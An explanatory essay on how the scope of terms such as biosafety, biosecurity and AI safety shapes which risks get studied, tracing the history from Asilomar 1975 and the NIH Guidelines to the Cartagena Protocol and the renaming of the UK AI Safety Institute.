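# How the scope of the term AI safety shapes which risks get studied

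## What do biosafety, biosecurity and AI safety mean, and how can a definition steer research?

Biosafety is the practice of working with dangerous microbes and toxins without accidentally infecting anyone or letting anything escape. US officials and arms-control diplomats mostly use "biosecurity" to mean keeping the same microbes and toxins away from people who would do harm with them. AI safety, a much younger field, seeks to prevent harm from artificial intelligence systems. Each term now has grants, committees and recognized experts attached to it, and people disagree about its scope, meaning which harms, actors and activities the definition includes.

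In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) say they think the disagreement over definitions has significant practical consequences, because the boundary of a field shapes what its members read, whom they work with, and whose advice governments seek.

### The usual contrast, and where it fails

Most introductions distinguish biosafety from biosecurity by intent. The World Health Organization's *Laboratory biosafety manual* (2020) limits biosafety to unintentional exposure and accidental release. *What is Biosecurity*, by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, defines biosecurity as protection against "the deliberate misuse of biology to cause harm" and leaves accidents to biosafety. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* (Beeckman and Rüdelsheim, 2020) quotes a US National Research Council slogan, well known in the field, that biosafety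 protects people from bad bugs and biosecurity protects bugs from bad people.

The slogan is not quite right, even inside the laboratory. WHO's *Laboratory biosecurity guidance* (2024) defines the aim of biosecurity as preventing "intentional or accidental" unauthorized access, and its glossary counts a theft that results from negligence as an accident. So if a technician carelessly leaves a freezer unlocked and somebody steals the contents, the theft counts as an accident as well as a crime. British usage has been even looser. When foot-and-mouth disease broke out in 2007, probably from a research site at Pirbright, nobody suspected intent, yet the official report referred to breaches of biosecurity. Brian Rappert describes the case in the opening chapter of Rappert and Gould's *Biosecurity* (2009).

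Farmers and veterinarians use "biosecurity" in another sense. For FAO, the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization, it is an integrated approach to managing risks to human, animal and plant health and the associated risks to the environment. These include crop pests, livestock diseases and invasive species. A farmer who disinfects her boots between two poultry sheds is practicing biosecurity in this sense, even though no terrorist threat is involved. "Biosafety" also has a second meaning in the Cartagena Protocol, an international treaty adopted in 2000, which applies the word to the risks of living modified organisms such as genetically modified crops. According to Rappert and Gould, many of the African scientists at a 2008 workshop on laboratory security in Kampala had until then met the word "biosecurity" in connection with controls on modified food crops.

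Spanish and French each have one word for both biosafety and biosecurity. Chinese also had only one for a long time, as the Chinese diplomat Wang (2014) explains in *Efforts to Strengthen Biosafety and Biosecurity in China*, but it now has two: *shengwu anquan* for biosafety and *shengwu anbao* for biosecurity. Even so, Chinese scientists tend to treat biosecurity as a branch of biosafety and to use the two terms interchangeably, according to Huang (2021) in *Assessing China's New Biosafety Law*. (FAO's usage is the reverse, because its biosecurity includes the control of modified organisms.) English translations of the law's name also differ. Huang calls it the Biosafety Law, while NPC Observer (2020) translates it as the *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*. The law defines the term broadly, as a state in which the country can prevent and respond to biological threats and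 in which biotechnology develops in a stable and healthy way, as translated in Asia CHS's *Emerging Biosecurity Landscape in China* (2026).

China had security rules for pathogens without much use for a separate word, though. Its ministries began to regulate the storage and exchange of pathogen strains in 1980, well before Chinese scientists took up biosecurity as a subject of its own. By the mid-2000s, on Wang's account, the rules required guarded entrances for the most dangerous microbes, two or more escorts for any shipment, and a report to the authorities within two hours of a theft. The Jamestown Foundation likewise judged, in *China's new biosecurity law gives limited insight into government priorities*, that blurring the two terms was unlikely to change regulation much. If definitions do steer research, they probably do it through something more concrete than the words available in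 a language.

AI safety has no agreed definition either. Harding and Kirk-Giannini collect several definitions. One, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, concerns the causes of *unintended* behavior in machine learning systems. Wikipedia's covers accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves would count any research project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, while others reserve the term for catastrophic risks or for the methods of safety engineering.

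### Accident, misuse and structural harm

An accident is harm that nobody intended. In April 2004, two researchers at a virology institute in Beijing caught SARS, the respiratory disease that had spread through China the year before. Wang reports that they had been handling SARS specimens in an ordinary laboratory without proper containment. A comparable AI accident would be a program omitting a penicillin allergy from its summary of a patient's notes, leading the doctor to prescribe penicillin.

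Misuse is harm that somebody intended. In 1984, members of the Rajneeshee cult put salmonella in salad bars in a small Oregon town to keep residents from voting in a local election, and about 750 people became ill. An everyday example with AI is a scammer who clones a young woman's voice and calls her parents to ask for money.

Structural harm comes from the way a technology changes incentives or institutions, and it can occur without an accident or malicious intent. Antibiotics are a biological example. Each prescription may be reasonable for the patient, but millions of them together breed bacteria that the drugs no longer kill. For AI, Harding and Kirk-Giannini include among recognized harms that automation can deepen economic inequality. A firm that replaces its junior clerks with software has made no error and committed no crime, and the effect appears only when most firms do the same.

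The laboratory definitions rest on a contrast between accident and intent, which leaves no obvious place for structural harms. A safety officer can investigate a leak and a police officer can investigate a theft, but neither has an incident to investigate when resistance rises gradually across a continent. The agricultural meaning of biosecurity comes closer to covering these harms, because it deals with trade, farming practice and ecosystems as well as single events.

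### Four routes from a definition to the laboratory

A definition of biosecurity can steer research by determining which applications qualify for biosecurity grants. Scientists read a funder's announcement before they choose what to propose, so the definition can influence them long before a panel rejects anyone. But a scientist may also keep the same project and relabel it, which leaves the research unchanged. At an Australian symposium in 2008, the organizers included laboratory guards, livestock disease, diagnostics and media reactions to outbreaks under biosecurity. Rappert and Gould note that some speakers used the event to ask for government money for their own specialties, such as the overlap between nanotechnology and biosecurity.

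When a definition creates legal duties, it often takes the form of a list. China drew up reference lists of 380 microbes that cause disease in humans and 123 that cause it in animals, sorted into four groups by risk. As Wang describes the system, a laboratory that wants to work with a microbe from the two most dangerous groups needs certification at the right containment level, approval for the particular experiments, and approval for the shipment. Nobody may work with such a microbe alone. A scientist who can choose between organisms therefore has a reason to prefer one from a lower-risk group, even if she disagrees with the definition.

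**The remit of a review body.** Many research institutions have a biosafety committee, which WHO describes as an independent review group that reports to senior management. A committee with a mandate for biosafety alone will ask whether an experiment could infect the staff. It will not ask whether the published result could help a poisoner, and there may be no other body that does. Remits matter for AI as well. In February 2025 the British government's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute and limited itself to harms with a clear perpetrator, such as cyberattacks and fraud, excluding bias and freedom of speech. Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), a comment by an American advocacy group, objected that this was like worrying about who flies an airplane and ignoring whether the airplane works.

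How a field is defined affects who counts as an expert in it, because journalists and legislators who want advice on a subject look for people in the field of that name. At the Kampala workshop, Ben Steyn, an adviser to South Africa's Surgeon General, argued that the diseases already endemic in Africa dwarfed any threat from deliberate attack and that scarce money should go to fighting those diseases. He was a biosecurity expert giving his view of priorities if biosecurity is defined broadly, but an outsider objecting to the field if it is defined narrowly. Participants in such meetings seem to know that the definition affects whose views get heard. At a forum in Budapest the same year, somebody proposed a high-level group to settle what biosecurity meant. Rappert and Gould record a later suggestion that the motive was at least as much to give newcomers, particularly those from outside the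 West, a hearing as to clear up confusion.

These routes differ a good deal in strength. A legal duty binds every laboratory that holds the microbe, while expert standing works over years through invitations and reputations, and is by far the hardest of the four to measure.

### Who draws the line, and which line they apply

Sociologists call arguments like the one in Budapest boundary work. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, used the term for scientists' efforts to separate science from everything else. He proposed that drawing this line, long a puzzle for philosophers, is also a practical problem for scientists. By drawing it well, they gain authority and career opportunities, deny both to people they regard as pseudoscientists, and protect research from political interference. The wish to prevent interference plausibly motivated the biologists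 who met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 to propose safety rules for their own gene-splicing experiments. In a later book, *Cultural Boundaries of Science*, Gieryn examined disputes over phrenology, cold fusion and organic farming and found no stable criteria that separated science from the rest.

Gieryn wrote about the boundary between science and non-science, which differs from the boundary of a field within science. Nobody calls a specialist in algorithmic bias a pseudoscientist for working outside AI safety. But money and status are at stake in both cases, so it makes sense to ask who gains from any definition, though the answer does not settle whether the definition is good.

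People do not always use the definition they announce. Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish between a *manifest* concept, which people take themselves to be applying, and an *operative* one, which determines how they sort cases. They borrow the distinction from the philosopher Sally Haslanger, who argued in *What Are We Talking About?* (2005) against letting ordinary speakers' intuitions settle what words such as "race" and "gender" mean. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that many AI safety researchers would profess the broad definition, which includes any work to reduce harm from AI, yet treat research on bias, misinformation or privacy as marginal. A biological example comes from the Budapest forum, where one working group rejected the plan for a definitions committee and preferred to abandon the word "biosecurity", but the forum's final report used the word throughout.

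Anyone who wants to measure the effect of a definition therefore needs evidence beyond mission statements. But an investigator who infers a funder's applied definition from the projects that won grants cannot then use that definition to explain why those projects won. She needs separate evidence of the definition, such as the reasons reviewers gave for rejections or the eligibility rules that applicants saw.

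### The rival explanation

Perhaps events, money or politics decide the matter first, and a definition only records that decision without causing anything. Three cases give this view considerable support. NTI credits the anthrax letters of 2001 with prompting a massive restructuring of the US rules on select agents, the listed pathogens and toxins whose possession, use and transfer the government regulates. Chinese officials had been drafting their biosecurity law since 2019, and Huang describes how the COVID-19 pandemic sped up its completion by October 2020. Center for AI Policy attributed the British institute's new name to wider politics. It said that governments had come to see AI as a form of national power, and that for some people "AI safety" had expanded to include emotional harm, a partisan subject in America.

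Belize is a more modest and perhaps clearer example. Its ministries of agriculture, health, trade and natural resources, along with customs and a standards bureau, each used to run part of what FAO calls biosecurity. A single agricultural health authority then took over much of the work, including biosafety. FAO lists tight budgets, duplicated jobs, outdated legislation, poor coordination and the requirements of international trade agreements as reasons for the change, but not a new idea of what biosecurity means.

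The two explanations can also both be true at different times. Huang attributes the late arrival of biosecurity in China to the country's focus on biosafety after the 2003 SARS outbreak. If she is right, the outbreak fixed the definition, which then directed attention for years afterwards. She is interpreting the history, however, and does not measure what Chinese scientists worked on.

The first test of whether a definition steered research is timing. If grants and papers shifted before the scope changed, the new wording is unlikely to have caused the shift. If they shifted afterwards, the definition may still not be the cause, because the scare that prompted it may also have redirected the money. Drafts complicate the timing further, because researchers can respond to a definition before it is adopted. Chinese laboratories, for example, could see a new law coming for at least a year.

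Comparing two microbes of similar danger, one on a regulated list and one just off it, is a better test of the list's effect than looking at the listed microbe alone. A terrorist attack or a budget increase should affect research on both in much the same way, but the legal duty applies to only one. If work drops only on the listed microbe, the list is the likely cause, whereas if work on both rises and falls together, an outside event such as an attack or a budget change is more likely. Anyone counting the papers would have to check the organisms and methods as well as the keywords, to avoid mistaking relabeling for a change in research.

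The same reasoning applies to an institute that narrows its remit. To judge whether the British institute's change had an effect, we need to know how much work on bias it supported before February 2025. If it supported hardly any, the announcement described an existing practice. If it supported a good deal, and that work stopped while similar institutes abroad with the old remit continued theirs, the change of scope probably had some effect.

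## How did biosafety come to mean containment in the laboratory?

Microbiologists have long caught the diseases they study. In 1951 the Texas microbiologists Edward Sulkin and Robert Pike published the results of a questionnaire sent to 5,000 laboratories. They counted 1,342 infections, of which about 3 percent were fatal and only a third had been reported in print. Just 16 percent followed a documented accident. Telling people to be careful would do little to prevent the rest, so safety officers had good reason to consider equipment and buildings as well as carelessness.

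Much of that equipment came from Fort Detrick in Maryland, where the US Army developed biological weapons from 1943 to 1969. Its safety staff, under the physician Arnold Wedum, studied how ordinary steps such as pipetting and centrifuging throw infectious droplets into the air. They worked with sealed cabinets that a person reaches into through gloves, and with rooms kept at lower air pressure than the corridor so that air leaks in rather than out. The safety office's job did not include asking whether the Army should be making the weapons at all. In April 1955, safety staff from Detrick and two other Army sites held the first of a series of conferences. The conferences gradually opened to civilians, and in 1984 the participants founded the American Biological Safety Association.

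Many molecular biologists came from chemistry or physics and had little training in handling germs. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes researchers handling viruses on open tables and sucking cultures into pipettes by mouth, with a plug of cotton in the pipette as a barrier. Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, from 1975 to 1981.

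### From one experiment to a moratorium

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to join bacterial genes to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters, and to put the hybrid into the bacterium *E. coli*. On June 28 Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, called him to object. *E. coli* lives in the human gut, so a strain carrying tumor-virus genes might settle in a researcher and spread. Berg consulted colleagues and that fall postponed putting the hybrid into *E. coli*. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi 2025) traces both the fear and the excitement about gene cloning to experiments that two of Berg's students, Janet Mertz and John Morrow, planned, carried out or abandoned.

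Berg also arranged a meeting on tumor viruses in January 1973 at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast, two years before the famous Asilomar conference. About 100 scientists reviewed the evidence and found no case of a known virus causing human cancer. They also argued about how much risk to accept. Francis Black of Yale suggested that five or ten deaths might be acceptable if the research led to control of cancer. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, replied that the dead could easily be people with no connection to the research.

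By then a new enzyme had made the technique much easier. It cuts DNA, leaving "sticky" ends, and pieces with matching ends will join even if they come from different organisms. Herbert Boyer described what the enzyme could do at a research conference in New Hampshire in June 1973. Two listeners asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, for a discussion of the hazards, and on the last morning the participants voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences. *Asilomar* (Baltimore, 2017), a set of slides by an organizer of the 1975 meeting, reproduces the letter. In it, Singer and Söll warned that some hybrid molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public, and asked for a study committee. The scientists were treating recombinant DNA as a laboratory hazard more than a year before anyone drew up an agenda for the 1975 meeting.

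The Academy asked Berg to take charge. In April 1974 he met six colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and in July eleven scientists signed the resulting letter. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) asked researchers everywhere to put off two types of experiment until they understood the hazards better or had ways to stop the molecules spreading. The first was building new plasmids (small rings of DNA that bacteria exchange) that could make bacteria resistant to antibiotics or able to produce toxins. The second was linking DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. The signers also asked the NIH director to set up a committee to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early in 1975. They admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk."

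Scientists already understood that whoever defined the categories decided whose work would stop. Stanley Cohen, Boyer's collaborator, learned that nobody at the April meeting had been a plasmid expert. According to Fredrickson, who draws on an earlier history by John Lear, Cohen feared that the restrictions would single out his own field and threatened to write a separate letter. Berg then invited him to sign.

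Researchers kept to the pause. Baltimore mentions no violation outside the Soviet Union.

### Who set the agenda at Asilomar, and what they agreed

The organizers met at MIT on September 10, 1974, and settled almost the whole format. Berg chaired the group, which included Singer, David Baltimore and Richard Roblin, and they added Sydney Brenner of Cambridge, England, to make it international. They asked three working groups to bring draft rules: one for plasmids and the viruses that infect bacteria, one for animal viruses, and one for DNA from animals and other complex organisms.

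Accounts differ on who picked the guests. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, say the guests included people chosen by the session chairmen, people doing or planning recombinant DNA research, and experts on its hazards. Fredrickson says that Berg took suggestions but chose the final list himself. The organizers counted 155 participants, of whom 83 came from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the news media.

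The National Academy of Sciences' printed program, *International Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), lists one policy talk on Monday after lunch and a Wednesday evening of talks by lawyers on responsibility and legal liability. Nearly everything else is molecular biology, with panels on guidelines for each kind of experiment.

Even on safety, the participants' expertise had gaps. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics of intestinal infection, challenged the members of the plasmid panel to raise their hands if they had experience with organisms that cause epidemics. They rather sheepishly admitted they had too little. Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant, later regretted the absence of ecologists. The conference never formally discussed an open letter from the activist group Science for the People, which asked for public participation before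 any decision.

Although Watson had signed the 1974 letter, on Tuesday he called for ending the pause without the plasmid panel's detailed restrictions. At the lawyers' evening session that followed, Roger Dworkin of Indiana University explained negligence and strict liability, and suggested offhandedly that the secretary of labor might end up with final authority over the research. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to show that they could finish the job themselves.

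The organizers stayed up that night writing a statement. On Thursday morning Brenner proposed a vote on one sentence: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." An overwhelming majority agreed. Only four or five people, among them Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, opposed the statement as a whole. That count may overstate the agreement. Cohen protested that he could not support something without seeing the wording, and Anderson later said he had voted yes because he had not had time to consider all the issues.

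### Why the organizers kept to safety

Critics have often complained that the Asilomar meeting ignored the ethics and wider uses of genetic engineering. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, answer that this was deliberate, because time was short and the applications were speculative and certainly not imminent, whereas the possible effects on public health were urgent. Baltimore wrote in his slides that human gene alteration and biological warfare "were left for the future. Science ruled." According to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), the organizers also expected talk of weapons to cause alarm, and argued that the 1972 treaty against biological weapons already covered them.

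The historian Susan Wright gives a less flattering explanation in an email quoted in Biosafety Now's *Spineless again*. She calls Asilomar a political event designed to support an earlier decision that NIH would develop voluntary controls, and says the organizers had to keep out military, industrial and medical applications. The dates partly fit this account. Peterson's chronology in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (2010) puts the chartering of NIH's advisory committee in October 1974, four months before the meeting. But Berg's group had openly asked for that committee in July, in the same letter that called for the conference, so the order of events is weak evidence of a hidden purpose.

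The two explanations probably overlap, because biologists with three and a half days to meet and officials waiting for laboratory rules would both prefer a question that such rules could answer. In Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), one of the few non-scientists at the meeting recalls bringing many of its leaders back twenty-five years later. The consensus at that reunion was that the conference had succeeded only because the organizers deliberately narrowed the questions.

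### Matching containment to hazard

*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) bases its conclusions on the principle that researchers should estimate the risk of an experiment and then match the containment to that risk as closely as possible. The estimate depends on where the DNA comes from, whether the species involved exchange genes in nature, what the new organism might produce, and how much of it the researcher grows.

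Containment takes two forms, which are used together. Physical containment relies on equipment such as the cabinets, filters and air locks used at places like Fort Detrick. Biological containment relies on a host bacterium and a vector, which carries the foreign DNA into it, that can both barely survive outside the laboratory. Brenner argued for biological containment on the Tuesday afternoon, and by the next morning a group of specialists had designed a safer vector on paper. Berg and colleagues set out four levels of containment.

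| Risk | Estimated hazard | Physical containment | Host and vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Well understood and very small | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | No special requirement |
| Low | A new kind of organism, but unlikely to be more harmful or to behave differently in nature | Also no mouth pipetting, limited access, cabinets for work that makes aerosols | Existing ones, until safer ones become available |
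| Moderate | A real chance of creating a harmful organism | Also gloves, filtered vacuum lines, negative air pressure | Markedly less able to multiply outside the laboratory |
| High | Possibly severe harm to staff, the public or the environment | Also air locks, showers, treatment of exhaust air and waste | Growth confined to the laboratory, as rigorous tests must show |

Suppose a biologist wants to copy random fragments of rat DNA in *E. coli*. The organizers thought DNA from warm-blooded vertebrates was more likely than DNA from frogs or flies to contain hidden viruses that could infect people, so the experiment counts as moderate risk. She needs a negative-pressure laboratory as well as a weakened host and vector. Once she has completely characterized a fragment, she may use an ordinary vector in the same laboratory, or move to a low-risk laboratory when safer vectors become available.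 If she had chosen a frog, a low-risk laboratory would normally have been enough from the start, with the safest host and vector she could get. If the DNA contained a toxin gene, she would have to postpone the experiment.

In June 1976, the NIH Guidelines replaced these recommendations with rules that NIH (1976) acknowledged were stricter. Physical containment ranged from P1, which the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare describes as a laboratory with standard equipment, to P4, a specially designed facility for potentially harmful or epidemic pathogens. A second scale, for *E. coli*, ranged from EK1, the standard laboratory strain with an approved vector, to EK3. An EK2 system had to pass laboratory tests showing that no more than one cell in 100 million maintained the foreign DNA under conditions meant to kill the cells. EK3 required confirmation by further tests, including some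 in animals.

Under these rules the rat experiment needed P3 and EK2. With DNA from an adult monkey, the biologist would have needed either P3 with EK3 or P4 with EK2, so a safer bacterium could make up for a less secure building.

The scale's weak point was the estimate of risk, which Berg and colleagues said would be "difficult and intuitive at first." Fredrickson points out that the experiments they wanted to restrict were the ones that could have supplied the answers. The scale also left out structural harms, which don't begin with an exposure or an escape.

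### How a recommendation became a condition of NIH money

The NIH advisory committee first met the day after the conference ended, and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. Nearly all the early members Peterson lists were biologists, and several had just attended Asilomar. A political scientist and an ethicist joined in 1976. Forty-nine biologists signed a letter in August 1975 complaining that the committee's July draft of the Guidelines had weakened the Asilomar standards, and in December the committee agreed on a stricter version. Fredrickson, the NIH director, held a public meeting on it in February 1976 and issued the Guidelines on June 23.

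Most of the daily work fell to a local committee rather than to the researcher or the national committee. The National Research Council's *Science and Security in a Post 9/11 World* (2007) describes the local committee as a group of fellow researchers and safety professionals who make sure that the institution has suitable facilities, practices, staff and training. NIH also came to require a member from outside the institution, as it already did for the boards that review experiments on patients. A biologist who planned to work with rat DNA therefore had to convince people on her own campus that she had a P3 room and knew how to work in it.

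NIH needed no new law because it could attach conditions to its grants and contracts. It planned to send the Guidelines to all of its roughly 25,000 grantees and contractors. But it could impose such conditions only on the people it funded. Congressional Research Service (1982) notes that the original version applied only to research that NIH supported. Putting the same rat DNA in the same bacterium posed the same hazard anywhere, but it was subject to the rules in a university laboratory with an NIH grant and exempt in the laboratory of a company without NIH funding. This was a realistic possibility, because Cetus, which Peterson lists as the first biotechnology company, had existed since 1971.

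NIH expected other laboratories to follow the Guidelines anyway, and they did so voluntarily, according to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015). Members of Congress introduced several bills in 1977 to regulate the research, but none passed. Five cities and two states adopted their own rules between 1977 and 1981, and in 1980 NIH set up a voluntary compliance program for laboratories it didn't fund. As late as 2007, the National Research Council found that only institutions taking federal money for recombinant DNA research still had to have a local committee, and that those that neglected their oversight were seldom penalized.

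The arrangement did have an advantage for researchers. Baltimore says the Guidelines were gradually relaxed because they "were not law and were judged by scientists." By January 1980 most experiments needed only P1 containment. Berg and Singer report that millions of experiments over twenty years produced no documented hazard to public health, and they side with those who had thought there was no risk. Even if they are right, the precautions may have been useful for other work. Grace reports that Berg considers the encouragement of physical safety precautions one of Asilomar's most important results.

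The meeting's rules mattered a good deal for the meaning of "biosafety," although Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that the meeting's legacy is its model of scientists governing themselves, not the particular rules. NIH at first called the local bodies biohazards committees, then renamed them biosafety committees in its 1978 revision. In 1984 NIH and the Centers for Disease Control published a manual that extended the same approach to microbes in general, including natural ones. The manual sorted laboratories into four levels of containment, called biosafety levels.

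## Which harms did biosafety leave out, and what became of them?

Biosafety levels offer little protection against intentional harm, or against an organism that a farmer sprays on a field. The Asilomar organizers knew about most of the problems they set aside. Other institutions later took up some of them, but a few still lack an institution that is clearly responsible for them.

### Biological weapons

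In his opening remarks, Baltimore reminded participants that the meeting was about hazards. Peterson reports that it did not cover whether to do the research at all, or how to keep it out of biological warfare. The organizers pointed to the 1972 weapons treaty, but that was weak protection because it came into force only a month after the meeting and provides for no routine inspections.

The Soviet Union had signed the treaty but had recently begun a secret weapons program. Matthew Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, says the affable Soviet delegates at Asilomar were involved in it. The statement accompanying the final declaration mentioned biological warfare, but South Seattle Emerald describes the passage as weak and full of loopholes.

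An open debate might have led NIH to give its committees some responsibility for misuse, though it would hardly have stopped a secret program. NIH's advisory committee discussed the construction of biological weapons in 1982, but the Guidelines remained a set of safety rules. Congress made it a crime to develop a biological weapon in 1990, and later controls on theft and misuse were called biosecurity.

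### Genetic alteration of humans

At professional meetings before 1975, scientists often discussed altering human genes. *Asilomar déjà vu?* (Stevens and Newman, 2025) quotes the historian Charles Weiner, who contrasted those discussions with Asilomar's focus on the safety of the tools, "the means, not the ends."

People outside biology brought the subject back. In 1980 Protestant, Jewish and Catholic leaders wrote to President Carter about genetic engineering, and in 1982 a presidential commission's report, *Splicing Life*, examined its use in humans. The commission's executive director was Alexander Capron, a lawyer who had spoken at Asilomar. NIH's recombinant DNA committee then began to review proposals to put genes into patients, and in 1985 it published a list of points that researchers should address. The first approved trial of a gene treatment started in 1990.

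For about three decades, the committee that Asilomar's organizers had asked for examined human genetic alteration, at least in patients. NIH later ended that role. NIH (2018) proposed to end its own review of individual gene-transfer trials and to amend the Guidelines' statement of purpose to make clear that they were about biosafety. According to NIH, most of the favorable comments supported dropping the duplicate reports because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already had jurisdiction. The change took effect in 2019.

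The FDA judges whether a treatment is safe and whether it works. It has no mandate to decide whether parents should be able to edit their children's genes, and in 2015 Congress barred it from considering trials with edited embryos. International summits have debated such editing, most recently in 2023, and Cobb says they eventually opposed it. *CRISPR Democracy*, in Issues in Science and Technology, objects to leaving the matter to scientists, arguing that the human genome belongs equally to every member of the species.

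Stevens and Newman argue that the technology has advanced quickly since the organizers of the 1975 Asilomar conference removed it from their list. The timing fits, but the omission cannot be the whole cause, because an NIH committee was looking at human experiments for most of the years in between.

### Release on purpose

The 1976 Guidelines forbade deliberate release. That was simple and cautious, but it meant that nobody at NIH needed a method for judging a release. In 1978 NIH allowed its director to make exceptions, and in 1983 it approved one for Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos, two plant scientists at the University of California, Berkeley.

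Lindow and Panopoulos worked with *Pseudomonas syringae*, a common bacterium on leaves. One of its proteins gives ice crystals a surface to form on, so plants that carry the bacterium freeze at slightly warmer temperatures. The researchers deleted the gene for the protein. They wanted to spray the resulting "ice-minus" bacteria on potato plants to compete with the ordinary kind and reduce frost damage.

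Jeremy Rifkin, an activist who opposed much genetic engineering, sued through his Foundation on Economic Trends, along with other groups. His lawyers relied on a 1969 law that requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions, so they did not have to prove that the bacteria were dangerous. A judge blocked the experiment in May 1984. In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), a federal appeals court agreed that NIH had not adequately considered how the bacteria might spread. The court kept the block on the Berkeley experiment but lifted the lower court's ban on NIH approving other releases.

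The White House divided the work among existing agencies in June 1986. Broadly, the Department of Agriculture took crops and plant pests, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took pesticides and many microbes, and the FDA took food and drugs. The first ice-minus field tests went ahead in April 1987, on strawberries and then on Lindow's potatoes.

This is the clearest case of another institution taking on a harm that biosafety had left out, though the agencies worked under laws Congress had written for other purposes. At the fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, participants spent several hours discussing how to measure the environmental risks of modified organisms. Cobb reports that somebody asked whether the EPA already had a framework for this, and the answer was no. *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment*, by an organizer of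 those discussions, traces the difficulty to 1975, when scientists came to equate physical containment with safety. Containment measures such as air locks and filters provide no basis for ranking the risks of an organism that has to live outdoors to be useful.

### A treaty with the opposite emphasis

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, which governments adopted in January 2000, uses "biosafety" for almost the opposite set of activities. It mainly covers trade in living modified organisms. The first shipment of an organism intended for release can go ahead only after the importing country has been notified and has consented on the basis of a risk assessment.

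A company sending modified maize seed to Kenya for planting has to go through this procedure, but a university sending a modified bacterium to a sealed Kenyan laboratory does not, because the Protocol exempts organisms destined for contained use. Kenya may still impose its own rules. An American biosafety officer would consider the second shipment part of her job but might never see the first. Neither the Protocol nor the NIH Guidelines covers dangerous germs that nobody has modified, because both apply only when someone has used a genetic technique.

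The Protocol, which the United States has never joined, also lets an importing government take account of socio-economic considerations, but only those that arise from an organism's impact on biodiversity, especially biodiversity's value to indigenous and local communities. A government that feared cheaper modified crops would ruin its small farmers would first have to connect that loss to biodiversity, and its decision would still have to be consistent with its other international obligations, including those on trade.

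Nothing comparable happened in the American system, where the organizers of Asilomar had mostly said nothing about economic effects. A few weeks before the meeting, Berg was horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had secretly moved to patent a key technique. Cobb thinks that if the news had come out, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way to get rich quick.

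The people most likely to raise such questions were not at the meeting. Peterson writes that the organizers invited Jonathan Beckwith, a Harvard microbiologist who belonged to Science for the People. When he could not come, they turned down the younger member he suggested because they wanted senior scientists, not representatives of organizations. Jonathan King of MIT, who had also taken public positions on social issues, said he never received an invitation, although Berg and Baltimore believed he had.

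Fifty years later, the organizers did invite activists and social scientists, and they put ownership and equity on the program. But Cobb noticed that few if any participants directly criticized the biotechnology industry or its focus on profit. Of the harms that biosafety left out, the economic ones have received the least institutional attention in the United States.

### Company laboratories and ordinary germs

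The organizers expected commercial production to be the most hazardous use of the technique because it would involve much larger quantities, so they invited scientists from General Electric, Merck, Roche and Searle. But the rules that came out of the meeting did not bind companies without NIH money.

A few local governments regulated research that the NIH Guidelines didn't cover. In 1977 Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the guidelines binding on everyone who used recombinant DNA in the city, regardless of who funded the work. Congress never did the same for the country. Federal rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA have a similar gap today, as NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains.

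The omission of unmodified germs is the hardest to defend on grounds of risk. In March 1973, before anyone had drafted a rule for recombinant DNA, smallpox virus from a laboratory at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine infected a visiting technician. She passed it on, and two people died. An unmodified virus had already caused the kind of harm that the Asilomar scientists feared their hybrids might cause.

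This omission arose because molecular biologists asked NIH for guidance on a new technique, and NIH regulated that technique. The 1984 manual extended the containment levels to natural microbes, but only as advice. So under the current Guidelines, a scientist needs her biosafety committee's approval to add a fluorescent marker gene to the tuberculosis bacterium, but not to grow the unaltered bacterium. Many universities review work with the unaltered bacterium anyway.

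### Did the narrow agenda protect research, or make agreement possible?

Susan Wright and Weiner both saw the narrow agenda as a way of protecting research from harder questions. Baltimore's remarks to an audience at MIT in 1974, quoted by Stevens and Newman, are some good evidence for this view. He said the coming conference was a way of "avoiding governmental responses," which he was sure would be too constricting, and added, "We're stuck between self-interest of scientists and the public interest."

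Later events partly support this reading. Congress passed no law, and NIH relaxed the Guidelines within a few years. Wright (2016), in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, traces the rise and fall of the controls in the United States and Britain. British trade union representatives wanted to keep the controls, but after 1978 worries about foreign competition and pressure to deregulate overcame their reservations. This suggests that evidence of safety was not the only reason the controls fell.

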